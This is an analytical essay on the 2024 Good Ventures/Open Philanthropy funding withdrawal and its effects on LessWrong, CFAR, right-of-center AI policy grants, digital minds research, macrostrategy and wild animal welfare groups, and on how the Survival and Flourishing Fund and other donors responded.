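Rose made some of these points himself. He thought the basic method made sense and that enough people had mentioned LessWrong for the result to be fairly robust. But he said the survey was bad at finding harm, even with questions about it, because the people who answered had mostly benefited. He also pointed out that donors can't judge what the next dollar will do from past averages. Users write most of what is on LessWrong, so extra money might add little. He guessed that returns diminished perhaps three to ten times more steeply there than at many other grantees, and called this "a very made-up number".

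The surveys are better evidence about why the funding ended. SPARC and LessWrong did best of the five in Open Philanthropy's own data, and both lost their funding. Open Philanthropy used the surveys as only one of many inputs, but they make it hard to attribute the cut to poor results.

### The youth camps, Epistea and CFAR

Much less is known about the other rationality organizations. The exit grants for the summer camps SPARC and ESPR are official evidence that their funding ended, but the reason could equally be the withdrawal or the reported policy on minors. SPARC depended less on paid staff, so it was probably better able to survive without the money.

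Habryka is the only source for the claims about Epistea and CFAR. In a LessWrong comment, he listed both among the organizations he thought could no longer get money through Open Philanthropy. Epistea runs FixedPoint, a workspace in Prague, and other projects in the city. Habryka did not say how much either organization had received before, whether it had applied again or what reason it was given.

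The withdrawal's effect on CFAR is especially hard to isolate because CFAR had other problems. It was Lightcone's legal parent when FTX made its grants, so the FTX estate sued CFAR, which could have worried any funder. CFAR also had the highest cost per point of the five organizations in the 2020 results. Open Philanthropy might have stopped funding it for poor cost-effectiveness even if Good Ventures had stayed in the area.

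Habryka's list is a poor guide to the overall effects of the withdrawal because it mixes organizations that lost money for different reasons. He included the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center that had closed after the university stopped it from hiring and raising money. He also included the Alignment Research Center, but explained that it mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. He was only guessing about Redwood Research, another AI safety group. He later added a few organizations and people that he thought could still get funding.

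Manifold, its festival Manifest, and Manifund, a related charity that helps donors fund projects, also come up in these discussions, but they lost no Open Philanthropy funding because they had never received any. Someone from the group wrote in November 2024 that its work had probably been too hard for Open Philanthropy to evaluate at first. The writer speculated that by the time the group was better established, its choice of speakers at Manifest had made it too much of a risk to Open Philanthropy's reputation.

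## The dispute over right-of-center AI policy grants

In the forum answer about Manifest's speakers, a user called Austin also quoted a LessWrong comment in which Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". Habryka thought this was because Moskovitz, a major donor to the Democratic Party, did not want people to associate him with the right.

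Habryka had pieced the claim together from things he had heard, and he warned readers that he was speculating. He was quite confident of the broad trends, but thought he was more likely than usual to have some details wrong because he believed the people he was describing made sure they could plausibly deny what they were doing.

He was especially worried about how other groups would react. He argued that any AI policy group that wanted to work with people on the right might lose all its funding, so these groups would avoid the right, and AI policy would become more partisan.

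The incentive could be strong even if the rule was much looser than he thought. Suppose a group has a budget of $1 million and gets 80% of it from Good Ventures, the share that Todd said was common. Another donor offers it $100,000 to work with conservative lawmakers. If the director sees a one in eight chance that accepting will cost the group its Good Ventures money, the expected loss is $100,000, as much as the gift. Most directors would refuse at lower odds than that, since losing $800,000 could close the group, so even a rumor might be enough to put them off.

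Habryka wrote that "billions of dollars" were creating this incentive. Good Ventures gave far less than that in a year across all causes.

### Robinson's denial and Muehlhauser's answer

Zachary Robinson replied "This is false" on November 7, 2024, in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, but gave no evidence. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Meet the team*, Robinson has been its chief executive since February 2024 and was previously Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, managing its communications and grantmaking teams. He therefore knew Open Philanthropy well, but he had started his new job four months before Good Ventures announced its withdrawal. He did not say whether he was relying on his own experience or on what former colleagues had told him since.

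Habryka asked Robinson for evidence, or at least for some idea of how he knew. Habryka also drafted the reply he would have liked to get. It said that Open Philanthropy had become much more hesitant to fund right-leaning political groups, but that Habryka's wording was too strong because Open Philanthropy would still fund some that looked good enough. Habryka was "pretty sure" that Robinson believed something like this.

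Robinson was right if he meant only that Habryka's sentence was too absolute, since a single grant would disprove it. But he did not address whether Good Ventures had become reluctant, which is what grantees needed to know. More than a year later, in February 2026, Richard Ngo objected that six readers had marked Robinson's comment as helpful when it offered only reassurance from an authority figure. Austin, one of the six, answered that he had wanted to thank Robinson for engaging at all, and that he also wished somebody would elaborate.

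A week after Robinson, Muehlhauser wrote in the post he published as lukeprog that almost all the American work his team funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. He did not think reducing catastrophic risks from AI was an inherently liberal or conservative goal. But most people in AI policy, whether or not Open Philanthropy funded them, were personally left of center and had more contacts on that side. He therefore considered work with conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected", and his team regularly recommended right-of-center opportunities to "several funders".

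Jason, the forum user who had worried about the speed of the withdrawal, noticed that Muehlhauser had not said Good Ventures was one of those funders. Jason did not think people should criticize donors for declining work that conflicts with their values. But he thought a donor this important to a field should be fairly open about what it won't fund, so other people can adjust. For example, someone who cared about an area the donor won't fund might decide to earn money and donate to it instead of working in it.

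Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy "some time ago" that it did not think it was the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He described the boundaries of this exclusion as somewhat fuzzy but pretty far from Habryka's "even slightly right of center", and he thought they might shift.

David Mathers, another forum user, asked what the "some kinds" were. Muehlhauser kept posting in the thread until January 2025 but did not answer him. Muehlhauser's wording leaves open whether Good Ventures would still fund research by a conservative group that did no advocacy. A small policy group reading the thread would have learned that the exclusion was real, but not whether it applied to them.

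Habryka was glad of the clarification. He was confident that most readers of the original post had thought Good Ventures had no substantial objection to right-of-center grants. His complaint seems fair, because even a careful reader like Jason had to infer Good Ventures' position from an omission. But Habryka's side also left out a detail. In April 2025, Aceso Under Glass listed Muehlhauser's comment among the links for Habryka's podcast interview and described it as being about Good Ventures "not funding right of center work", without the qualifier "some kinds".

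### Habryka's test with a language model

Habryka tried to check his claim against Open Philanthropy's published grants. He gave GPT-o1-preview, an OpenAI language model, a spreadsheet of the grants since January 2024 and asked whether any went to a "right of center" political think tank or organization in the United States. The model found none. When asked to confirm, it replied that his claim appeared to hold within the United States.

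Jeff Kaufman, another forum user, suspected that the model had not classified the grants as political. He suggested asking it the same question about the left. Habryka did so in the same chat, and the model listed 11 of 151 grants as left-of-center policy work. Those grants totaled $6.4 million, or 4% of about $162 million.

The count of eleven grants on the left and none on the right is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the model applied a much looser standard to the left. Its largest example was $2.5 million for the Plant Based Foods Association, included partly on the grounds that people on the left often support plant-based food. It also counted farm animal welfare work, advocacy for foreign aid in South Korea and Japan, two groups that campaign for more housing, and the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a think tank that it described as centrist to center-left.

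Kaufman did not consider the housing groups very left or right. He was more willing to count the Clinton Health Access Initiative and the Albright Stonebridge Group, since Democratic politicians had founded them, but he doubted that either was really a political organization within the United States. If the model had applied the same strict standard to the left as to the right, it might have found almost nothing on either side.

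None of the 11 grants was for AI policy. Habryka suspected that some of the AI grants leaned left in ways the model could detect, and he considered asking it to examine them more closely, but he had to leave. He therefore didn't compare left-leaning and right-leaning groups working on AI, the comparison most relevant to his claim. He admitted that the response didn't "seem great" and invited others to repeat the test.

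The spreadsheet was probably incomplete too, because a total of $162 million is low for most of a year and none of the 11 grants was dated later than June. Habryka noted that so soon after the change, there might not be many counterexamples even if he was wrong. Comparing the AI policy grants from before and after the change, and having people who know American think tanks classify them, would have been more informative.

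### The Foundation for American Innovation and other named groups

The most relevant grant of 2024 was the July exit grant to the Foundation for American Innovation for AI policy research and advocacy. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy both say that it followed support from June 2023. Open Philanthropy also lists a $552,500 grant to the same group for the same purpose, presumably the 2023 one, and Good Ventures lists it too.

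These two grants, worth $976,000 together, are better evidence than anything the two sides cited. Good Ventures was willing to fund a right-of-center American group's work on AI policy, including advocacy, but the 2024 grant, made a month after the announcement, was meant to be its last. That grant disproves Habryka's claim if the claim is read literally. Because it was an exit grant, though, it also supports his belief that Good Ventures was withdrawing from such groups.

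Neither funder gave a reason, so the case is only suggestive. Good Ventures might have objected to the group's politics, or Open Philanthropy might have been disappointed with its work. Losing Good Ventures would not necessarily have closed the group, because it had other supporters. The Hewlett Foundation paid for the think tank's general operations and for "The Realignment", its podcast about the changing political consensus.

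The counterexamples that forum users offered are weaker. One user pointed to three grants for immigration policy work at the Niskanen Center, which people from the libertarian Cato Institute had founded, but considered Niskanen centrist with a libertarian bent, not definitely right-leaning. The user also mentioned a 2021 grant to the Nolan Center for Justice, part of the American Conservative Union, which runs the conservative conference CPAC. That group is clearly conservative, but Open Philanthropy funded it as part of its work on criminal justice reform, three years before the change Habryka described. The grant shows that Open Philanthropy had no permanent objection to working with conservatives, but not what Good Ventures would accept in 2024.

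Max Nadeau offered as a counterexample Civita, a Norwegian think tank that Open Philanthropy supported to discuss aid policy with conservative lawmakers in Norway. Habryka replied that he had obviously been talking about American politics, where being on the right means something quite different. Because he had written "any policy work", the example does count against his claim as worded, but not against the explanation he gave, since a grant in Norway would hardly embarrass a donor among American Democrats.

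Habryka did not cite a specific refusal either. When a LessWrong user asked for examples, he wrote that he knew of no public ones and was uncomfortable disclosing what he had heard privately about particular organizations. Muehlhauser didn't name any right-of-center group that another donor had funded on his team's recommendation. Both men may have had good reasons for discretion, but outsiders can't check either account.

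### Working with Republicans without being a conservative group

Much of the dispute depended on what people meant by "right of center". A conservative think tank starts from conservative principles and tries to persuade people who share them, while the Horizon fellowship is nonpartisan and places people with technology expertise in both Democratic and Republican congressional offices. Muehlhauser used Horizon as his example when he wrote that Good Ventures "can and does directly fund" plenty of work that engages with the right. He expected Good Ventures' grantees to do more of this work after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in November 2024.

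Habryka had already narrowed his claim earlier that month, after a LessWrong user brought up Horizon. He said that Open Philanthropy did fund explicitly bipartisan work and did not require its grantees to be on the left, and that many of its staff would love to fund more groups on the right but couldn't because of Moskovitz. He still thought the two parties were treated unequally. If a former Horizon fellow became a prominent Republican and publicly credited the program, he thought there was a decent chance of that jeopardizing its funding, while a prominent Democrat could do the same without trouble. He also thought it helped that Horizon looked very professional, made no public statements and would probably be happy to adjust its messaging if Open Philanthropy asked.

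This version is more plausible than the original, but it is a prediction about something that hadn't happened. It also weakens the argument about incentives. Habryka had first said that a group might lose everything for wanting to engage with people on the right, but Horizon engaged with them and kept its funding. The remaining worry is that groups will talk to Republicans but avoid looking like their allies.

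Another LessWrong user, who also thought the refusal to fund the right was a mistake, doubted that all the work described as bipartisan really was. The user suggested asking what percentage of an organization's staff is Republican. Some organizations with a 90% Democratic staff work well with both parties, the user wrote, but others have few Republican contacts and only a cursory understanding of what Republicans think. Muehlhauser's own account of who works in AI policy suggests that many nonpartisan groups probably have few Republican staff. That would be true even if Good Ventures had no political preferences, so it isn't evidence that Good Ventures excluded right-of-center groups. But it makes the loss of a group like the Foundation for American Innovation more serious, because a mostly left-of-center field has fewer people who can do the same job.

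### Whether money or good proposals were scarce

Muehlhauser did not think the exclusion should affect what people did. His team had searched for right-of-center grant opportunities for years and found only a few that met its standard for reducing catastrophic risks from AI. He wrote that "millions (maybe tens of millions)" of dollars were available from other donors, and he urged anyone who wanted to start a right-of-center group working on these risks to apply.

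Habryka didn't believe that proposals were the bottleneck. He thought Open Philanthropy never met most of the people who could do good work on the right, partly because of its own earlier choices and those of Good Ventures. He also knew of one or two projects that eventually got funding, and he felt that Open Philanthropy's involvement had been slightly unhelpful. Muehlhauser guessed that his team hadn't been impressed by those proposals, even though he counted being right-of-center in a project's favor.

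The exclusion may itself have contributed to the shortage of good proposals. Conservatives who might have started AI safety groups would have been less likely to apply if they had heard that the field's largest donor would not support them. But Muehlhauser's team had been looking for years, and if the shortage began before the exclusion, something else must have caused at least part of it. Muehlhauser didn't say when Good Ventures told his team about its limits, so it is unclear which came first.

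They also disagreed about how much other donors could do. Muehlhauser had acknowledged that these donors decline most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, and Habryka concluded that groups on the right must be getting much less money. That doesn't quite follow, because a proposal needs only one donor to accept it. If Open Philanthropy showed a proposal to five donors, and each independently had a 70% chance of rejecting it, at least one would accept about 83% of the time. Donors probably tend to dislike the same proposals, so the true figure would be lower. Habryka guessed that most such grants went unfunded, but said he would not be very surprised if 60% found a donor.

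Habryka also estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, including for his own AI policy team. Habryka offered to bet on a figure above 90% for the whole organization but excluded AI policy, where he had much less information and could imagine a substantially lower share. Muehlhauser is better placed to know the AI policy share, since his team handled the recommendations. Even so, a group that finds another donor has to satisfy that donor's preferences, and may wait longer and receive less money.

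### The argument about polarization

Some people thought that avoiding the right could be worth the drawbacks. One LessWrong user, who worked at an AI company or a government institute, considered the 2024 presidential election extremely important for AI safety. This user thought Open Philanthropy could reasonably give up some AI safety grants to gain political influence, especially since companies were now doing most of the important technical research. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy would have very little influence on who won. He also thought that giving up grants to avoid one party, while being deceptive about it, was worse than simply spending less, because it left everyone with a false picture of the field.

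The Republican victory made the focus on Democrats look worse, because safety groups now needed contacts in the party they had mostly neglected. A commenter on the 2025 podcast still thought that focus had been right before the election, arguing that safety groups could never have won over the Trump administration because the people who wanted faster AI development had more money.

Mathers cared more about the motive. He had no problem with Good Ventures turning down right-wing ideas it believed were bad, but he would find it "a lot dodgier" if Moskovitz turned down work he had no objection to, just to keep his influence among Democrats. Mathers somewhat suspected the second motive, but there is little evidence for either. Habryka said Moskovitz had made "relatively concrete statements" about avoiding the right, but he did not quote any. Moskovitz did describe a fear of political retribution,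 but it concerned campaigns he continued to fund.

No public case shows that the exclusion changed how AI policy groups behaved. An example would be a group saying it had dropped a project with Republicans to protect its funding. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had a chilling effect in general, which makes some effect on policy groups likely, but he wasn't talking about political parties.

Even if AI policy did become more partisan, Good Ventures would not be the only possible cause. In December 2024 Habryka himself said, without much confidence, that President Biden's executive order on AI was a major driver of polarization because it mixed the risk of extinction with more immediate and more politicized concerns. If he was right, the order would have divided the parties over AI whether or not Good Ventures funded conservative think tanks.

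## Research on digital minds, macrostrategy and animals after the cut

Good Ventures ruled out research on digital minds when it was only a possible new focus area, so there was little existing support to withdraw. Researchers mainly lost the growth they could have expected if Open Philanthropy had opened a program.

That loss is hard to quantify because the program never had a budget. Moskovitz understood that the field needed little money at this stage, but he wrote that he felt "more than fully occupied" with AI safety.

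### Whether the research could wait

In early 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts when the first digital mind might exist, meaning a computer system capable of subjective experience. The experts gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 65% by 2100, and the median expert gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle. Many also expected the total welfare at stake to grow rapidly once the first ones existed. But the sample included people who study digital minds professionally, who probably find the idea more plausible than most other researchers do.

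The research also bears on AI safety. Safety researchers test, retrain and restrict AI systems and want to be able to shut them down. If a system has interests that matter morally, some of this could wrong it. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025*, which Caviola and Saad help to write, summarizes work by Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred arguing that developers of a very capable AI face a dilemma, because they risk a catastrophe if they don't align it with human aims and commit a serious moral wrong if they do. Habryka had told Moskovitz in 2024 that he thought effective altruism would have lost its way if it did not consider whether "the minds we aim to control" have moral value.

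False beliefs about consciousness could cause problems too. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and runs its own funds, described two in its 2026 *Request for Proposals* on digital minds. Public sympathy for AI models could block steps that would make them safer, or people could dismiss real evidence that a model has feelings. Longview also thought society might soon make lasting choices about the position of AI systems, perhaps before the science had improved much.

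The usual reply is that other problems deserve the money more, as Mark MacCarthy argued in a piece for the Brookings Institution. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that there was "zero evidence" of conscious AI today and urged developers not to build systems that seem conscious. Robert Long of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare, answered that the research Suleyman cited had found no obvious technical barrier to building conscious systems in the near future. Both statements could be true, because Suleyman's is about current AI and Long's is about future systems.

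A donor could also accept that digital minds matter and still put safety first. If humans lose control of advanced AI, they will not be able to protect anyone's welfare. Better AI tools may also make research on digital minds much easier later. Eleos lists using AI progress to advance welfare research among its priorities.

This argument is fairly convincing for basic philosophy of mind, which Longview is also less likely to fund unless it connects to practical questions. It is weaker for training researchers, which takes years, and for advising companies that are already making decisions. Anthropic, for example, has already given its Claude models a way to leave some distressing conversations, and someone had to decide when that was appropriate, whether or not the research was ready.

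### Who paid for digital minds research

Between the closure in June 2024 and Good Ventures' return in October 2025, other funders paid for the field's growth. The largest known gift came in May 2024, just before the closure became public. The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, gave $5 million to endow a New York University program on animal and AI minds, and Polaris Ventures added $1 million, according to *Announcing a $6,000,000 endowment for NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy* (2024).

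The $6 million endowment made the program a permanent center, but it does not pay for a large staff. At a typical payout of 4% to 5% a year, it yields $240,000 to $300,000. The center did take on new work, including projects on comparing welfare between species and on legal personhood for nonhumans, according to its 2024 annual report.

Eleos received its tax exemption in July 2024, a month after the announcement. Holdings' *Eleos Ai Research Inc*, a nonprofit directory entry, lists revenue of $762,000 and assets of $463,000. Impala's *Eleos AI Research Inc*, from another directory, lists the same revenue for 2024 and an annual budget of $300,000, almost exactly the difference between revenue and assets. So Eleos seems to have raised more than twice what it spent in its first year. According to Impala's summary, no single funder supplied half of the revenue, but a language model wrote the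 summary, and neither directory names the donors.

Anthropic also became important to the field. It supported the 2024 report *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, hired Kyle Fish to work on the subject, and arranged for Eleos to assess the welfare of one of its models. But Anthropic would face the costs if researchers concluded that its products have interests, so the field still needed independent donors.

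The first large call for proposals on digital minds came almost a year after Good Ventures closed the area. In May 2025 Longview, the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures launched the Digital Sentience Consortium and published the call, *Digital Sentience Funding Opportunities*, with a July 9 deadline. The consortium offered research fellows $55,000 to $100,000 a year if paid through a university, or $80,000 to $125,000 if paid directly, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*.

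The consortium could not fund every project its reviewers liked, and after the round closed, Longview was still seeking donors for about $2.5 million of projects that it had vetted and considered ready to start. That figure comes from Granted AI's *Digital Sentience Fund*, a directory's copy of Longview's own page. It is probably the best estimate of the field's remaining funding gap in the second half of 2025, although Longview was raising money and had a reason to present the projects favorably. Good Ventures might not have funded all of them either, but $2.5 million is less than half a percent of what it gave on Open Philanthropy's advice in 2023.

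According to the newsletter's review of the year, the Astera Institute also plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade to find out how the brain produces conscious experience and intelligence. This is mainly neuroscience, so it should not count as a replacement for grants to people who study AI systems.

By 2026 Eleos was recruiting through the training program MATS. MATS's *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)* advertises for people who could help Eleos run more events, including a workshop for legal experts. Good Ventures had reopened the area by then, so this later growth may not be due entirely to other donors.

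### Macrostrategy and the Future of Humanity Institute

There is much less evidence that the closure hurt macrostrategy. Habryka's list of people he thought could not get Open Philanthropy's money included several who write about the long-run future, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg. Habryka knew the field well, but he was guessing about who was eligible, and he did not report that any of them had applied or been refused. He explained that he meant money for the work they considered most important, and he later made an exception for Carl Shulman, another researcher in the field.

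Good Ventures probably did restrict macrostrategy grants to some extent, since in October 2025 it became willing to consider more of them than before. A restriction can do harm even if no application is refused, because people who hear about it may not apply. Showing that this happened would require testimony from such people, and Habryka did not cite any.

Forethought does macrostrategy research on how to handle the transition to very advanced AI, and it depends on donations. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), it asked for $3.9 million to expand through June 2027, or $2.4 million to continue at its baseline. Longview and Coefficient Giving had both evaluated the group and were recommending it to donors they knew. Coefficient Giving's staff therefore thought well of at least one macrostrategy group. But the appeal uses the name Coefficient Giving, so it dates from after the partial reopening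 and doesn't establish how Good Ventures treated Forethought before then.

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, was the best-known center for macrostrategy, but its closure should not be attributed to the withdrawal. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024, two months before the announcement. Open Philanthropy had awarded it £13.3 million, part of which remained unspent, and the hiring freeze limited how it could have used more.

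The timing may still have mattered to the people who worked there, because they had to find new employers or donors shortly before the field's largest funder decided not to enter new areas. This is a reason to look at what happened to their later projects, but it does not make Good Ventures responsible for the closure.

### Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities worked on digital minds, farmed invertebrates and wild animals, so the withdrawal affected it in all three areas. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, its representative cited recent publications on shrimp and farmed insects as examples of work Good Ventures had supported, but gave no example about wild animals.

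This may explain why Wild Animal Initiative wrote, in its *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, that Rethink Priorities had not been receiving Open Philanthropy's money for wild animal work. Both accounts can be true if nearly all the lost support was for farmed invertebrates. An older grant is consistent with this. In September 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $468,004 over two years for research on sentience in poorly understood species, according to Longterm Wiki. That grant would have run out about three months after the announcement, though it is unclear whether Rethink Priorities asked for a renewal.

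The Navigation Fund promised to sustain Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026. In November 2024, the organization's other invertebrate projects and its wild animal projects still had no secure funding. About a year later, it expected to spend about $915,000 on invertebrates through the end of 2026. That was more than half of the roughly $1.6 million a year that its animal welfare department needed to continue at the same level. It also had the money to hire someone to lead its work on insects, shrimp and wild animals.

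All of that $915,000 came from gifts that donors had designated for invertebrates. Rethink Priorities did not plan to spend any unrestricted money on invertebrate projects in 2026, partly because it had so little and partly because several of its unrestricted donors preferred other uses. In stronger years it had put close to $500,000 of unrestricted money into animal welfare. If the Navigation Fund stopped giving, Rethink Priorities would have little money to replace its grants.

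The representative's speculative claim about digital minds is harder to check. The organization had raised some replacement money for that work but no long-term commitments. The finances of the Worldview Investigations team, whose work includes this research, are at least consistent with that. Rethink Priorities tries to keep a year of spending in reserve for each department, and the team had about half that on September 30, 2025.

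| Department | Estimated 2025 spending | Restricted assets, September 2025 | Months of spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and development | $1,035,000 | $1,265,000 | 15 |
| Animal welfare | $1,595,000 | $1,405,000 | 11 |
| Surveys and data analysis | $355,000 | $220,000 | 7 |
| Worldview Investigations | $825,000 | $445,000 | 6 |

The surveys team was almost as short of money, though Good Ventures had not withdrawn from any of that team's areas, so the low reserves are weak evidence that the withdrawal was to blame. The Worldview Investigations team also kept working on digital minds. In 2025 it built a model that combines theories of consciousness to assess AI systems, and estimated how many digital minds might exist by 2050. For 2026 it planned a new initiative on AI cognition and wanted $130,000 to study how law and society should respond if AI systems turn out to be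 conscious.

The organization's accounts also provide a better test of Habryka's claim that a group doing any substantial work in a closed area could lose all its funding. In late 2025 Open Philanthropy was still commissioning global health research from Rethink Priorities, and it had agreed to match up to $400,000 of unrestricted donations to the global health team through 2027. Such matching money can pay for salaries and other running costs, unlike the small project grants that animal groups received in late 2024.

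So a group could work on insects, wild animals and digital minds and still get fairly flexible support for other work. This is strong evidence against a general blacklist. It is less informative about AI safety, where Habryka said the policy did most of its damage. The matching money may also have come from a donor other than Good Ventures.

### Wild animals and invertebrates

Groups working on wild animals had an advantage over digital minds researchers because they already had grants that another donor could replace. The Navigation Fund made a non-binding commitment to sustain funding through 2026 for every regular grantee that Open Philanthropy's farm animal program could no longer support. For Wild Animal Initiative, whose grant ran until June 2026, that meant about $1 million for the second half of the year. New York University's wild animal program got another year and a half at about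 $200,000 a year. The commitment did not cover wild animal work at Animal Ethics or Rethink Priorities, because Open Philanthropy had not funded it at either group.

Wild Animal Initiative still expected to cut its budget, probably from about $4 million a year to about $2.4 million. Most of the cuts would fall on its grants to academic researchers, which it expected to reduce by 50% to 80% while keeping most or all of its own staff. It wanted to be able to operate without funding from either Open Philanthropy or the Navigation Fund by the end of 2027, and a smaller budget would make that easier.

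The rescue therefore did more to preserve organizations than to sustain the field's growth. Open Philanthropy had been increasing its grants for wild animals since 2019, whereas the Navigation Fund planned no further grants in the area until at least 2027. Digital minds research, by contrast, had little funding to lose in 2024, and new donors then paid for it to expand.

By 2026 the wild animal field had survived, and its organizations wanted to grow again. Katz and colleagues (2026), in *Five Wild Animal Welfare Organizations estimate $3-8M in room for additional funding*, asked groups how much more money they could use in 2027 if each extra dollar had to do at least 75% as much good as a dollar spent on their best existing program. The five groups that took part gave estimates totaling $3.16 million to $8.23 million. Katz, who works for one of the groups, did not vet the figures independently.

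Most of the five groups' existing money went to Wild Animal Initiative, so the field still depended heavily on one organization and its donors. Katz and colleagues discussed a dedicated fund for wild animals, which would protect the field if a general animal charity fund changed its priorities. But they saw a risk that other donors would assume the new fund had taken care of the problem and give less. Wild Animal Initiative's representative had the same worry about the Navigation Fund's rescue in 2024, and tried not to sound too cheerful in case readers concluded that everything was fine.

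The Navigation Fund planned to decide in late 2026 whether to support the groups through 2027. When the fund made its original commitment, Wild Animal Initiative thought there was a moderate chance that its grant would be renewed for 2027 and a low chance of support after that.

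## How other funders responded

The Navigation Fund is the only large donor known to have replaced Good Ventures' grants one by one. It was clearly responding to the withdrawal, since it offered to sustain the groups that Open Philanthropy's farm animal program could no longer support. Other funders mostly followed their own plans. Longview Philanthropy said it made its digital minds grants because the subject was important, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had already expanded before June 2024.

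### SFF's totals from 2023 to 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications and recommends grants, and a donor, usually Jaan Tallinn, pays for them. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives a total for each round up to 2024, and Longterm Wiki has a copy of SFF's home page from February 2026 with totals by year.

| Year | Yearly total on SFF's home page | Sum of the announced rounds |
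|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $16 million | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $33 million | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $41 million | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $35 million | $34.9 million |
| 2026 | Not in the February copy | $63.6 million (main round only) |

Two things probably explain most of the difference between the two sets of figures. The 2023 rounds include $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, the program whose running costs Open Philanthropy had declined to support. Without Lightspeed, they total $32.7 million, which matches the home page. In 2024, SFF started a committee that makes grants without waiting for applications, which probably accounts for much of the extra $17 million.

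According to the home page's figures, SFF's giving doubled in 2023, the year after FTX collapsed and the year before Good Ventures withdrew. It rose by another $8 million in 2024 and then fell. One would not expect this pattern if Tallinn had set out to replace Good Ventures.

Much of the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) large 2026 round came from Moskovitz, whose withdrawal had left the gap. SFF lists many of that year's grants under both his name and Tallinn's, with two amounts. If the amounts are in the same order as the names, Moskovitz's grants add up to about $29 million and Tallinn's to about $34 million, almost exactly the total of Tallinn's 2025 round. Moskovitz would then account for nearly all of the growth in SFF's main round. By the time of the 2026 round, Good Ventures had reopened some of the closed areas.

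SFF's rounds are also hard to plan around. It expected to distribute $5 million to $15 million in its main 2024 round and distributed $19.86 million. In 2025 it expected $10 million to $20 million and recommended $34.33 million. The 2026 total was more than twice the top of the estimate. A group deciding in the spring whether to hire someone couldn't count on money that SFF didn't expect to give.

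### How the S-Process divides the money

SFF chooses grants through the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Tallinn first picks a group of evaluators, called recommenders (twelve in 2025). They declare their conflicts of interest, read the applications and talk to some applicants.

For each applicant, every recommender then draws a curve showing how much good another dollar would do. A recommender from a 2021 round described setting the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between. The recommenders meet several times to argue about applicants, using software that shows where they disagree, and revise their curves along the way. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, and these curves determine how much of his money each one directs.

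The software then simulates the recommenders taking turns. In the 2021 version, each recommender placed $1,000 per turn with the applicant that had the highest value on that recommender's curves, given what the applicant had already received. This continued until the money ran out or no recommender saw a use for more. Tallinn can still adjust the final amounts.

In an invented example, Ana and Ben each have $300,000 to give, in steps of $100,000, to a forum and a policy group. Ana rates the forum's first dollar at 10 and the policy group's at 6. Ben rates them at 4 and 9. Both lower their rating of another dollar by 2 for every $100,000 an applicant has already received. The numbers in brackets are the current ratings of whoever is choosing.

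| Turn | Who chooses | No recusals | Ana recused from the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Forum (10, against 6) | Policy group (6) |
| 2 | Ben | Policy group (9, against 2) | Policy group (7, against 4) |
| 3 | Ana | Forum (8, against 4) | Policy group (2) |
| 4 | Ben | Policy group (7, against 0) | Forum (4, against 3) |
| 5 | Ana | Forum (6, against 2) | Nothing (0) |
| 6 | Ben | Policy group (5, against 0) | Policy group (3, against 2) |

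With no recusals, each applicant gets $300,000. If Ana has to recuse herself because she is a friend of the person who runs the forum, the forum gets only $100,000. The policy group gets $400,000, and Ana returns the last $100,000 because she sees no more use for it. If Ben recused himself instead, the forum would still get $300,000, since he never chose it.

Lightcone was in a similar position to the forum. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka called SFF "quite strict about recusals" and said the recusals substantially reduced Lightcone's grants. A recusal rate of about half doesn't mean an applicant loses half the money, because the loss depends on whether the recused people were its strongest supporters. Friends of Lightcone's staff are probably more likely than average to think highly of it.

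The 2021 recommender thought recusals mattered less than one might expect, because someone else often wants to fund the same group. The field is small and most people in it know each other, so without recusals, friends would be deciding each other's salaries. The rule therefore seems right, even if it is expensive for Lightcone.

Because the software does not require consensus, an applicant needs only one or two enthusiastic recommenders. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran a main track with six recommenders and two smaller tracks, on freedom and fairness, with three each. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that the main track recommended $46,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the freedom track recommended $1.56 million. MIRI received both amounts. SFF also adds a simulated recommender that averages all the recommenders'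 curves, but it directed only about a tenth of the money that year.

A grant from Good Ventures needed several people's approval in turn. Groups that some people admire and others strongly dislike, including several that lost Good Ventures' support, have a much better chance in the S-Process. Reputation still matters, though, and the 2021 recommender advised applicants to avoid associations that make people uncomfortable.

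### What SFF funded in the closed areas

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants reached most of the areas that Good Ventures had stopped funding, though the fund did not announce a program for that purpose. It recommended $1.31 million for Lightcone and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation. Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations team, which studies digital minds among other things, got $166,000. Two macrostrategy groups, Forethought and the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, got $163,000 between them, and the youth camp organization FABRIC got $85,000.

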